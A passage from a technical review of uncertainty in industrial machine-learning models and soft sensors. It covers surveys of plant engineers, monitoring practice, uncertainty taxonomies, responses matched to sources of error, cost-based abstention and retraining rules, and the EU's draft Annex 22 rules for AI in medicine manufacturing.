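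The software monitors its accuracy on the sheets that the factory measures. If the accuracy stays below a set threshold for some time, the software retrains the model and replaces the old one only if the new one scores better. According to Li and colleagues, the average error in operation has stayed within 10%. Accuracy could still have fallen substantially, since the error for the current could have risen from 6.9% to 9.9% without exceeding this limit. At a measurement rate of 0.3%, only about 30 of the 10,000 sheets would have been measured, which makes the average error uncertain by about 14% of its value. The system gives no uncertainty for individual predictions.

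Larger losses are possible. On the etching line described by Li, Hsieh and Cheng, the average error more than quadrupled after a new product arrived. If the display factory's errors grew by the same factor, an alarm set at three times the normal standard deviation would go off after about two measured sheets on average. By then the factory would have produced about 670 sheets.

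## Surveys of engineers and of the research literature

Three sites, the etch chamber, the ethylene plant and the display factory, are too few to establish which problems are common. Questionnaires cover more plants in less detail. In 2009, a committee of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science asked its member companies how they control their processes, and Kano and Ogawa published part of the results.

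### Two questionnaires from Japanese companies

Nineteen companies answered the question about their use of soft sensors. Three had a standard for them and always applied them when necessary, seven applied them without a standard, four used them sometimes and five did not use them. The 14 companies that used soft sensors reported 439 of them, or about 31 each. Three quarters (331) estimated a quantity in a distillation process, 86 were for reactions and 20 for polymerisation.

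Neural networks had dominated research on soft sensors since the mid-1990s, but only three of the 439 sensors used one, while 392 used some form of linear regression. Kano and Ogawa explain that most plants stay within a narrow operating range, where a linear model fits well. By using linear models, these plants also avoided the approximate methods that neural networks need to estimate parameter uncertainty.

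The committee had already surveyed 26 companies about their hardware sensors, and *Data-Based Process Monitoring, Process Control, and Quality Improvement* (Kano and Nakagawa, 2007) reproduces the answers. The table shows the problems that engineers named in each questionnaire.

| Soft sensors (2009) | Share | Hardware sensors (2004) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to changes in the process | 29% | Time-consuming maintenance | 27% |
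| Cost of acquiring data | 22% | Need for calibration | 21% |
| Work of building the model | 14% | Ageing | 15% |
| Work of preparing the data | 7% | Insufficient accuracy | 13% |
| Inadequate accuracy since installation | 7% | Long delay or slow response | 10% |
| Accuracy lost to changes in operating conditions | 7% | Large noise | 8% |
| Difficulty in judging reliability | 7% | Low reproducibility | 2% |
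| Cost not justified by the benefit | 7% | Others | 4% |

Both lists add up to 100%, so each figure is a share of the problems named, and the 29% does not mean that 29% of soft sensors had lost accuracy. The hardware figures exactly match 26 companies naming two problems each, with 14 of the 52 answers for maintenance and one for low reproducibility. The soft-sensor figures are close to what the 14 users would give by naming one problem each. In that case, four companies chose changes in the process, three chose the cost of data and one chose the difficulty of judging reliability, so one company changing its answer could have reversed the order of the top two.

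Larger groups of answers are less sensitive to such small numbers. Accuracy problems make up 43% of the soft-sensor answers, and the work and cost of building the model another 43%. Among the accuracy problems, engineers named process changes about four times as often as changes in operating conditions. Kano and Ogawa's examples of process changes include a catalyst losing activity and scale building up on equipment. In the terms used here, process changes are mostly relation changes, while new operating conditions are input shifts.

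For hardware sensors, maintenance, calibration and ageing make up 63% of the answers, compared with 10% for noise and low reproducibility. Many of the experiments with deliberately added faults tested random noise, which was a minor complaint in these companies. However, the answers measure how much trouble a problem causes, not necessarily how large the error is. A company that recalibrates its gauges every month may have accurate gauges and still name calibration as its main problem.

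The 7% for reliability could mean that engineers found soft sensors easy to judge, since many could compare them with a laboratory value every day. It could also mean that few companies had tried to calculate the uncertainty of a prediction. Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, use questionnaire results to identify the main practical issues, which include reliability, process changes and differences between individual machines.

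Soft sensors are also used to check hardware. Kano and Nakagawa report that making an online analyser more reliable accounted for 18% of the stated purposes for soft sensors at Mitsubishi Chemical. Disagreement between a soft sensor and an analyser does not by itself show which is wrong, so one team combined a soft sensor with statistical monitoring of the whole process to check a gas chromatograph at an ethylene plant.

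The 2009 questionnaire also covered model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead. When asked what theory should improve, engineers most often named coping with process changes (26%), followed by the relation between a model's accuracy and the quality of control (24%). Seventeen of 19 companies did not use self-tuning controllers, which adapt by themselves. Kano and Ogawa attribute this partly to distrust of a black box. Attitudes have changed in at least some plants since then, as the learning algorithm at ENEOS Materials shows.

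### How companies monitor deployed models

The plants in the 2009 questionnaire could monitor a soft sensor by its residuals whenever a laboratory or analyser value arrived. Recent surveys cover other industries, where many companies do less monitoring. In an international survey reported in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), companies left many of their production models unmonitored. Practitioners said they had no monitoring practices, had to build their own tools or did not know which metrics to choose.

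*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which is based on a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, cites an earlier global survey of 188 practitioners. In the earlier survey, companies that monitored their models mostly monitored the inputs. Input monitoring cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and output if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The Japanese engineers named process changes as a problem most often, although some of these changes, such as scale on a heat exchanger, would probably also alter the recorded temperatures.

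*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews eight interview studies and seven surveys of practitioners. The interview studies mention 44 challenges and the surveys 22, perhaps because interviewees can raise any problem, while survey respondents often choose from a list. The challenges include opaque models, deciding how to involve people, connecting monitoring tools to varied production software, and keeping monitoring effective as the number of models grows.

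More models would mean more false alarms in factories too, because each additional monitor adds some. But the interview studies mainly cover finance, healthcare, retail, telecommunications, education, government and the car industry, and don't mention process plants or chip makers. Neither these studies nor the Japanese questionnaires measure what share of factory models anyone checks after installation.

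### What the research literature covers

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) sorted 186 papers from 2015 to 2026 into 16 categories of uncertainty, and a paper could belong to several. The largest category, with 89 papers, was uncertainty about whether a system meets its safety requirements and specifications. Uncertainty about the environment and uncertainty about the model had 53 papers each. Only 24 papers dealt with data quality or changes in the distribution of data, and 22 with sensors and measurement.

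This ranking is a poor guide to factories because of how the survey selected its papers. An automatic filter by journal, conference and year removed 2,517 of the 2,726 records from the main database before anyone read their titles. Most of the accepted journals and conferences were about software engineering, and none specialised in measurement science, chemical engineering or chip making. The search also required the term "cyber-physical system" or its abbreviation, which many papers about soft sensors do not use. Only two of the 22 papers on sensors and four of the 24 on data were about industrial processes.

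The apparent importance of sensors also depends on what the reviewers count. When Khan and colleagues classified the causes of uncertainty, data and sensing appeared in 66 papers, three times as many as in the category for sensors and measurement. A noisy sensor may cause uncertainty about a machine's state, and therefore about whether the machine is safe, so the same problem can belong to different categories depending on whether a reviewer looks at the sensor, the state or the safety. A single author coded the papers for each question, mostly from the abstracts, so another reader might have sorted them differently.

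The classification by stage of use is more relevant to factories. Of the 185 papers that gave the stage, 91 placed uncertainty in operation, 35 in development or testing, and 59 in both. This is consistent with the 2009 questionnaire, in which engineers named loss of accuracy after installation about five times as often as inadequate accuracy from the start. The most common response was to optimise the use of resources (72 papers), which limits the effects of uncertainty without necessarily reducing it. Forty papers used probabilistic or Bayesian methods.

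The terms also vary between papers. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 ways of describing uncertainty. It lists nine definitions, under five names, for the place in a system where uncertainty occurs. "Static uncertainty" has two meanings. For Yong and Brintrup, it is a figure from a certificate or data sheet. In one of the frameworks that Mäkelburg and colleagues review, it is an unknown value that stays constant, such as a pressure gauge's fixed offset. If the certificate omits that offset, it is static uncertainty only in the second sense.

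Mäkelburg and colleagues propose a single model that combines the existing descriptions, and they demonstrate it on a self-driving car. One framework they draw on, by Walker and colleagues, ranks uncertainty by how much people know about it, from complete knowledge to total ignorance. If an engineer can give a probability distribution for the error of the film chamber's thermometer, the uncertainty is statistical. If the engineer knows only a range of possible errors, Walker and colleagues call it "scenario uncertainty". A 1 °C bias that nobody suspects falls under total ignorance. The four-part division does not make this distinction, although the propagation law works only with statistical uncertainty.

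Reviews of predictive maintenance show that researchers seldom connect accuracy to a decision. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) covers 212 studies of models that include physical knowledge, such as a law of crack growth. The studies consistently report that these models predict better than conventional ones, but only a minority compare a model with the same model without the physics. Most of the studies are about lithium-ion batteries and bearings.

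No study in the review linked its gain in accuracy to better maintenance decisions or lower costs. Suppose a model predicts that a bearing has 400 hours left, and the plant can replace it at a scheduled stop in 168 hours or at the next one, in 336 hours. The plant accepts at most a 5% risk of failure. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 60 hours, the risk of waiting for the later stop is about 14%. Reducing the standard deviation to 50 hours lowers the risk to 10%, so the plant would still replace the bearing at the earlier stop. With a standard deviation of 30 hours, the risk is below 2%, and the plant can wait.

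This calculation requires a standard deviation for each prediction. Braun and colleagues list models that estimate their own uncertainty as a priority for future research. They describe ten studies that predict the future condition of equipment by combining a separate physical model with a learned one. In their summaries, they mention an uncertainty estimate for only three, which concern a battery, a crack in an aluminium joint and the insulation of an electric motor.

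### Other ways to classify uncertainty

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a three-layer classification that Kläs and Vollmer had proposed that year. Model fit is the error that remains when the model works under the intended conditions with good inputs. Data quality covers the additional uncertainty from poor inputs, such as a blurred photograph. Scope compliance is the likelihood that someone is using the model in the situations for which its developers built and tested it.

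Suppose the film model's errors have a variance of 4 nm² under normal conditions and 8 nm² on test wafers processed while the thermometer was unusually noisy. Model fit then accounts for 4 nm² and data quality for the additional 4 nm². If the tests included only recipes near 400 °C, a wafer processed at 420 °C is outside the scope, and neither figure applies to it. Adding the data-quality layer to model fit does not count the same noise twice, because that layer contains only the additional uncertainty. Adding the four parts of Yong and Brintrup's division would count the same noise twice.

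Kläs also points out that information that helps to estimate uncertainty may be useless for the prediction itself. For example, the time since the last gauge calibration does not determine the film's thickness, so a model trained only to predict thickness would probably ignore it, but that time could help to predict the size of the error. Kläs mentions using one model for the outcome and a separate one for its uncertainty.

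The scope layer includes relation changes, which Kläs considers unavoidable in the long term for most models because test data always come from the past. One of his examples is that German authorities introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. Residue in the film chamber can make a model wrong even though every reading is still within the tested range, so the scope needs a time limit, such as a maximum number of wafers since the last cleaning. A drifting gauge is a data-quality problem if the test data included similar errors, but otherwise the model is arguably being used outside its tested scope.

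Gruber and colleagues start from the statistical definition of aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of the outcome for given inputs, and call all other uncertainty epistemic. They divide epistemic uncertainty into estimation uncertainty, which comes from limited data, and model uncertainty, which comes from a model of the wrong form. They then examine how data collection affects uncertainty, and argue that the split into aleatoric and epistemic is too simple to describe these effects.

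Errors in recorded outcomes are one source of uncertainty. Suppose a pump leaks in 5% of its cycles, and technicians record the wrong condition 2% of the time, whether or not the pump is leaking. They record a leak in 98% of the leaking cycles and 2% of the sound ones, which is 4.9% + 1.9% = 6.8% of all cycles. A model trained on these records learns a leak rate of 6.8% instead of 5%, and adding more records with the same error rate does not correct it.

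Missing outcomes can also bias a model. Suppose 4% of wafers have films that are too thick, and inspectors are four times as likely to send these wafers to the laboratory because their colour looks wrong. About 14% of the measured films are then too thick. If the sensors do not record the colour, the model overestimates how often films are too thick. Gruber and colleagues show that the relation between inputs and outcome stays correct if the choice of wafers depends only on the recorded inputs. A plant can therefore safely send extra wafers to the laboratory because of unusual sensor readings, as long as the model uses those readings.

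The table shows roughly how the three classifications correspond.

| Yong and Brintrup | Kläs | Gruber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input signals | Data quality | Errors in the inputs |
| Parameters | Part of model fit | Estimation uncertainty |
| Each prediction | All three layers contribute | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty |
| Performance on held-out data | Model fit | Noise, estimation variance and squared bias |
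| Performance after deployment (mentioned but not defined) | Scope compliance | Differences between training and deployment data |
| No category | Part of model fit | Wrong form of model |
| No category | No category | Errors in outcomes, missing data |

The four-part division has no category for a model of the wrong form, such as the straight line fitted to the curved film response. Performance figures reflect that error only if the laboratory has measured wafers at temperatures where the line and the curve differ. Walker's older framework has a category for the model's structure and another for how much of the real system the model includes.

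Kläs combines noise, parameter uncertainty and the wrong form of model in one layer, so an engineer cannot tell from a large model-fit error whether the plant should measure more wafers, choose a more flexible model or accept the noise. Gruber and colleagues separate these causes but leave measuring each one to later work, so an engineer would need other methods to monitor them.

None of the three has a category for the effect of predictions on the process. Gruber and colleagues briefly mention, as a complication after deployment, that a model's predictions can change real-world behaviour. In the film chamber this happens all the time, because a controller acts on the predictions.

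## Matching the response to the source

When a controller acts on a model's predictions, failing to respond to an alarm soon affects the product. The right response depends on the source of the uncertainty, and a fix for one source can do harm if the cause is another.

| Source | Signal to watch | First check | Fitting response | Harm done by the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input signals | A sensor disagrees with its neighbours, sticks at one value or no longer fits the heater power | Compare the sensor with a reference instrument and find out when the offset began | Calibrate, replace or bypass the sensor | Retraining builds the fault into the model, and predictions go wrong once someone repairs the sensor |
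| Parameters | Sampled models disagree, or readings are far from the training data | Confirm that the unusual readings are real | Run and measure products under those conditions | More data from the usual conditions hardly helps |
| Each prediction | The interval is wide or crosses a specification limit | Compare the expected cost of an error with the cost of a measurement | Withhold the prediction and measure that product | Retraining on similar products leaves the noise unchanged, and a controller may react to the noise |
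| Performance | Residuals no longer average zero, or too many true values fall outside their intervals | Rule out a faulty sensor and a faulty laboratory instrument | Retrain, or use a simpler rule until there is enough new data | Recalibrating a good sensor hides the change and gives false readings to everything else that uses the sensor |

The table has no separate row for a model of the wrong form. Such a model's residuals show a poor fit under some conditions but not others, and the remedy is a more flexible model.

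### One alarm with two possible causes

Suppose a control chart on the film model's residuals raises an alarm. Recent predictions averaged 100 nm, but laboratory measurements of the same wafers averaged 98 nm. The recorded temperature is the usual 400 °C, and sampled versions of the model agree as closely as before. The alarm belongs in the performance row, so the plant first looks for a faulty instrument. A second laboratory instrument confirms the 98 nm.

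Two explanations remain. The thermometer may read 1 °C too high, so that the heater's controller, which relies on it, has cooled the chamber to 399 °C. Or the chamber may be at 400 °C, with residue on its walls making every film 2 nm thinner. The recorded temperature, the predictions and the laboratory values are the same in both cases. Lower heater power would suggest a thermometer error, but a check against a reference thermometer gives clearer evidence.

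If the reference reads 399 °C, and the offset appeared after engineers fitted the model, a technician corrects the thermometer and leaves the model unchanged because it was right. The heater then brings the chamber back to 400 °C, and the films return to 100 nm.

Retraining would also stop the alarm. A model refitted to the recent wafers predicts 98 nm at a recorded 400 °C, so the controller raises the setting to 401 °C and the films come out at 100 nm. But once someone replaces the thermometer, the chamber is really at 401 °C and the film is 102 nm thick, while the retrained model still predicts 100 nm.

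If the reference reads 400 °C, the process has changed. The plant can clean the chamber, or lower every prediction by 2 nm until the next cleaning. Suppose a technician instead adjusts the thermometer to read 1 °C lower to make the predictions match. The heater then warms the chamber to a true 401 °C, and the films return to 100 nm. After the next cleaning, the films are 102 nm thick, but the model still predicts 100 nm. Until someone notices, every other model and alarm that uses this thermometer also receives a reading that is 1 °C too low.

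A repair aimed at the wrong source of error can still make the predictions match the laboratory measurements, so a smaller error afterwards does not prove that the repair fixed the cause.

### Working without a sensor

Repairing a sensor may have to wait for a maintenance stop. Suppose the film chamber's pressure gauge reads 1 Pa too high and nobody can reach it for a week. The false reading adds 5 nm to every prediction. Combined with the usual scatter of 2.0 nm, this makes the typical error 5.4 nm.

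The plant can bypass the gauge by giving the model a constant 10 Pa. The real pressure normally varies by 0.5 Pa, which changes the film thickness by 2.5 nm, so the typical error with the gauge bypassed is about 3.2 nm. In a model with many related inputs, holding one constant can create combinations that never occurred in training. It is safer to fit a reserve model without that sensor in advance, while the sensor still works.

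A simpler rule is to predict the plant's long-run average of 100 nm for every wafer. If past films varied by 4 nm, this rule's typical error is 4 nm, which is better than trusting the faulty gauge but worse than bypassing it. If instead a thermometer reads 1 °C too high and no controller reacts to it, the model's typical error is only 2.8 nm, so the plant should keep using the model until the repair. A constant prediction also gives a controller nothing to act on, so only laboratory values can guide corrections to the recipe.

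### Measuring where the model is ignorant

When the parameters are uncertain, the process conditions of new measurements matter more than their number. With data from sixteen wafers processed between 398 and 402 °C, the film model had a parameter uncertainty of 1.5 nm at 404 °C. Four more wafers at 400 °C would reduce this only to 1.48 nm, while four at 404 °C would reduce it to 0.83 nm.

Trial wafers can also reveal that the model has the wrong form. With the slightly curved film response, the straight line predicts 107.5 nm at 404 °C, but the real average is 104 nm. Noise leaves an uncertainty of 1 nm in the average of four wafers, so a gap of 3.5 nm would probably be detectable.

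### Setting an abstention threshold from costs

A trial wafer improves the model. Measuring a doubtful production wafer protects that wafer's later processing, whether or not the model learns anything from it. The plant should withhold a prediction and measure the wafer if

chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision > cost of a measurement

Suppose the film must be between 95 and 105 nm thick, a measurement costs €20, and a bad wafer that passes unnoticed costs €400. Measuring is then worthwhile when the chance of a bad wafer exceeds 20/400, or 5%. With a standard deviation of 2.0 nm, a wafer predicted at 100 nm has a 1.2% chance of being outside the limits. The expected loss is about €5, so the plant accepts the prediction. At 102 nm the chance is 6.7% and the expected loss €27, so the plant measures the wafer. It accepts predictions between 98.3 and 101.7 nm.

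If the standard deviation rises to 2.5 nm, the accepted range shrinks to 99.5–100.5 nm. The rule therefore relies on calibrated uncertainty. If the predicted standard deviation is 2.0 nm but the true value is 2.5 nm, a wafer predicted at 101.7 nm has a 9.7% chance of being bad, about twice what the plant intended to accept.

Laboratory capacity may be the tighter limit. If predictions vary around 100 nm with a standard deviation of 1 nm, about 9% of wafers fall outside the accepted range, but the laboratory can measure only 4%. The plant could measure just the riskiest wafers, but it would have no measurements of typical wafers for monitoring the model's average error. If it reserves half the capacity for randomly chosen wafers, it must accept wafers with up to a 9% chance of being bad, and the control chart needs twice as many produced wafers to detect a bias.

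The same reasoning applies when a model predicts categories. Yong and Brintrup's 80% certainty threshold for the hydraulic rig would suit a plant where a missed error costs five times as much as a check, provided the stated certainty is calibrated. They did not derive the threshold from costs.

### Scheduled and triggered retraining

A plant can retrain its model at fixed intervals or when a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the plant produces 100 wafers a day and retrains every 30 days, and a sudden change makes every film 2 nm thinner. The change can happen on any day, so on average 15 days, or 1,500 wafers, pass before the next retraining. A cumulative sum chart with a threshold of 10 nm would detect the change after about 260 wafers.

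Scheduled retraining works better when the change is slow. If residue makes the film 0.1 nm thicker every week and each refit brings the model up to date, monthly retraining keeps the bias below about 0.4 nm. The chart hardly reacts to a bias below 1 nm, so it would take at least ten weeks to respond. Many plants face both types of change and can use both rules.

An alarm also comes before the plant has enough data for a complete refit. When the chart detects the 2 nm change, the laboratory has measured only about ten wafers since the change began. Their average residual gives the new offset to within about 0.6 nm, which is accurate enough to shift all predictions. The plant cannot tell from ten wafers of one recipe whether the effect of temperature has changed too, so it needs wafers from several recipes before it refits the slope.

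Neither rule keeps out data from a faulty sensor. TCL China Star's display factory replaces its model only if the new one scores better, but a model retrained on faulty readings will score better on test products whose readings have the same fault. Engineers therefore need to check the sensors before each retraining.

### Deciding when to calibrate an instrument

Calibration can also follow a fixed schedule or respond to a trigger. Fixed intervals are easy to document, but instruments drift at different rates. Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration*, compared four rules for deciding when to calibrate.

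Public records of instruments that repeatedly drift and undergo calibration are scarce, so one study adapted NASA's simulated data on jet engines that run until they fail. It treated the sensor readings with the clearest trends as drifting instruments, set a limit for each reading at 55 to 80% of the way from its starting level to its final one, and inserted up to three artificial calibrations per engine. A neural network then used the most recent 40 engine cycles to predict how many cycles remained until a reading crossed its limit. On the dataset with the steadiest drift, a Transformer's average error was 13.8 cycles, compared with 15.1 for LightGBM, the best conventional model.

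The reactive rule waits until a reading crosses its limit, which counts as a violation, and then calibrates. The fixed rule calibrates at regular intervals. The forecast rule calibrates when the predicted time remaining falls to a safety margin. The cautious rule replaces the forecast with a pessimistic estimate from a second network, chosen so that drift should come sooner than estimated in only 10% of cases. Each calibration carries a penalty of 1 and each violation a penalty of 5.

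| Dataset | Cost: reactive | Cost: fixed | Cost: forecast | Cost: cautious | Violations: forecast | Violations: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1,734 | 1,862 | 1,193 | 2,516 | 90 | 26 |
| FD002 | 23,412 | 20,553 | 16,298 | 29,101 | 2,047 | 152 |
| FD003 | 28,830 | 24,528 | 9,140 | 9,339 | 13 | 11 |
| FD004 | 20,706 | 18,572 | 15,445 | 22,136 | 2,296 | 823 |

The cautious rule had the fewest violations, but it cost more than the forecast rule on all four datasets and more than waiting for a violation on three of them. The cost formula for abstention helps explain why. The cautious rule calibrates when there is a 10% chance of a violation within the margin. At a cost of 5 per violation, the expected loss is 0.5, while a calibration costs 1. A 20% trigger would suit these costs better. The cautious rule would cost less than the forecast rule only if a violation cost about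 10 times as much as a calibration on FD004, 12 times on FD002, 26 times on FD001 and 105 times on FD003.

The fixed rule had as many violations as the reactive rule on every dataset, for instance 289 on FD001. This suggests that a scheduled calibration did not reset the drift in the calculation, so the comparison is weak evidence about fixed intervals in real plants. The engine readings also have trends because the engines wear out, so the sensors were correctly measuring a change in the machine. The study can therefore compare scheduling rules, but it does not show that a network can recognise a drifting instrument. A plant that recalibrated its sensors in response to such trends would make the mistake described in the performance row of the response table.

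### Six software agents

The architecture that Yong and Brintrup first published in 2019 divides monitoring and response among six kinds of software agent. These are programs that run independently and exchange messages, so a plant can add or remove an agent without rebuilding the rest.

A Sensor Agent passes on each sensor's readings. The Aggregator Agent requests readings from the Sensor Agents, waits for all of them to reply, and combines the data. A Predictor Agent runs a model on the data to calculate a prediction and its uncertainty. The Decision Maker Agent combines the Predictor Agents' results, compares the uncertainty with a threshold, and can request that a model be updated or suspended. The Model Trainer Agent trains the models and starts or removes Predictor Agents. The User Interface Agent displays the results and lets people change the system.

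Yong and Brintrup describe five scenarios for these agents.

| Scenario | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| An uncertain prediction | Warn the user to disregard it, and reduce the uncertainty with more data or better sensors |
| A sensor added or removed | Retrain only if the model's uncertainty changes enough to justify the cost |
| A noisy or corrupted sensor | Filter its signal or set it to zero |
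| Several models for one task | Combine their predictions, taking into account the uncertainty of each |
| An outdated model | Retrain it when its predictions become relatively uncertain, or try other models |

They tested only the first, on data from the hydraulic rig, with a prototype that displayed predictions and uncertainties on a web page as new data came in. They left sensor failure, model combination and model updating to future work.

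The untested responses have weaknesses. Setting a faulty signal to zero is harmless only if zero is a typical value. In the film formula, a pressure of 0 Pa instead of 10 Pa lowers the prediction by 50 nm. An Aggregator Agent that waits for every sensor needs a time limit, or one dead sensor could stop all predictions. Retraining whenever uncertainty is high is risky because a failing sensor can raise the uncertainty, and the model would then be retrained on that sensor's faulty data.

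### Correcting a frozen model from outside

A frozen model's parameters may not change after validation. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a method that corrects a frozen model's output without changing the model. ROAM's developers include the researchers who developed MCC, the method for correcting suspect readings.

ROAM distinguishes five causes of error: a fixed sensor offset, a sensor scaling error, a hidden change in load (such as different raw material), a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation between the model's internal state and the output. Before deployment, engineers add known faults to training data and collect the model's errors on real training runs. Software uses both to fit linear formulas for the effect of each cause on the prediction.

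In operation, ROAM starts over whenever conditions change, for instance after maintenance. A large language model reads the shift logs, the maintenance records and a few statistics from the first readings. For each cause, it gives a direction between −1 and 1, and a strength and a confidence between 0 and 1. The first estimate is the direction multiplied by the strength, and the confidence determines its variance. The language model runs only once per operating interval and does not make the predictions.

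Suppose the film plant's log mentions that someone refitted the pressure gauge during cleaning. The language model suspects an offset and gives it a direction of −1 and a strength of 0.6. If one unit on this scale is worth 5 nm, the first estimate of the correction is −3 nm. Let its standard deviation be 2.5 nm. The first laboratory value then arrives, 5 nm below the prediction, with the usual scatter of 2 nm. Bayes' rule combines the two:

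new estimate = −3 + 6.25/(6.25 + 4) × (−5 + 3) ≈ −4.2 nm

The standard deviation falls to 1.6 nm. Sensor readings and process signals also update the estimates of the causes to which they relate.

ROAM applies only part of the estimated correction, and almost none when the evidence is weak. It first multiplies the estimate by the ratio of its size to the sum of its size and standard deviation, here 4.2/(4.2 + 1.6), or about 0.73. It then multiplies by a risk factor that shrinks if the estimates are uncertain or unlike anything in the training data. With a risk factor of 0.8, the applied correction is about −2.5 nm, and the prediction falls from 105 to 102.5 nm for a film that is really 100 nm thick. If the readings look abnormal, a trust factor reduces sensor-related corrections by up to half.

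Zong and colleagues tested ROAM with seven types of prediction model on two tasks of the kind used for MCC, estimating the slurry concentration in a 50-metre thickener in Nanjing and the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermenter. The models were trained only on data from normal operation. In the thickener, ROAM reduced the average error by 18 to 21% under hidden changes, such as different slurry or a chemical dosing failure. Even then, the models explained only 31 to 39% of the variation. In the penicillin batches with process faults, the reduction was 7 to 25%, depending on the model, so the paper's headline figure of over 20% applies mainly to the thickener.

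The table shows the average error in the thickener for one of the models, a small recurrent network, in thousandths.

| Version | Hidden changes | Changes visible in the inputs | Sensor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 22.96 | 0.67 | 2.34 |
| Corrected with delayed measurements only | 20.46 | 0.66 | 2.20 |
| ROAM without the language model | 18.47 | 0.56 | 1.86 |
| Complete ROAM | 18.33 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
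| ROAM without the risk and trust factors | 5.31 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| Retraining the whole model | 22.90 | 0.48 | 2.29 |

Under hidden changes, most of the reduction came from the delayed measurements and the process signals, and the language model contributed only about 3%. Replacing it with language models from other companies changed the errors by no more than 5%, which is consistent with this small role. A plant without good logs might therefore lose little, although Zong and colleagues regard missing text records as a bottleneck.

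Without the risk and trust factors, the error under hidden changes fell to 5.31, but the error under changes visible in the inputs rose above that of the frozen model. The cautious default settings thus avoided a loss of about 0.2 under visible changes but left the error under hidden changes 13 units higher. A plant where large errors are costly might prefer weaker limits, if it could test them on its own data first.

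Zong and colleagues state that ROAM does not guarantee an improvement. It increased a Transformer model's error under the thickener's sensor fault by about 7%. It works less well when several causes change sharply at once, and it assumes that conditions stay roughly constant within each interval. It only partly corrected a severe aeration fault in the fermenter. Under normal conditions, all seven models explained more than 99.8% of the variation in the thickener, which suggests that a digital twin of the plant generated much of the data. Zong and colleagues call for longer tests in which the corrected estimates feed a controller.

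### Frozen models and the EU's draft rules for medicines

A plant may have to keep a frozen model because a regulator or customer relies on the plant's validation of that exact version. Retraining produces a different model, and the old test results no longer apply to it. In medicine manufacturing, the European Union and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspectorates, plan to make such a restriction explicit. They published the draft rules in July 2025 as *Annex 22* to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice.

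The draft covers models in critical uses, defined as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits only static models, whose parameters no longer change, and only if the same input always gives the same output. Models that keep learning, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications".

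This would affect several of the methods described so far. A Bayesian neural network that draws 50 random sets of weights for each prediction can give different answers for the same input. An engineer could probably solve this by storing 50 sets and reusing them for every prediction. An ensemble or a Gaussian process already gives the same answer every time. ROAM would be harder to fit in. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but its corrections depend on new data and a language model, so an inspector could well treat the combined system as adaptive.

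Under the PIC/S draft, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable. Manufacturers should also set a threshold so that the model makes predictions only when suitable, and consider having it mark results with very low scores as "undecided". The draft does not define a confidence score or require scores to match observed error rates. A manufacturer could therefore set a threshold on a badly calibrated score, and the error rate among accepted predictions might be much higher than intended.

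Under the draft, manufacturers should regularly monitor the model's performance, check whether the inputs are still within the range for which they tested the model, and define metrics for input drift. Monitoring performance as well as inputs matters because the relation between inputs and outputs can change while the inputs stay the same. The draft does not prescribe a response to drift, but manufacturers must document any change to the model, the system around it or the process, evaluate whether the model needs a new test, and fully justify a decision not to retest. Replacing a sensor would probably count as such a change, so even a response that leaves the model unaltered would require documentation.

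People who approve predictions one at a time can miss a loss of performance. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) describes a model that classified the risk of production incidents. Its developers had trained it at a sterile manufacturing site, and the company later used it at a packaging site. The model rated every incident there as medium or low because words such as "sterile" were missing from the reports. Each rating looked plausible to the quality team that approved it. Reviewers did not discover that some incidents should have been rated high until they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the model at a new site.

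The consultation on the draft ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The text was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had expected to finish it by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the publication date.

The ban on adaptive and probabilistic models may not remain. Many commenters asked for rules based on risk. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the page for an expert workshop held on 30 June and 1 July, lists questions about how to accommodate and validate such models. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its effect on patients and product quality instead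 of by its type.
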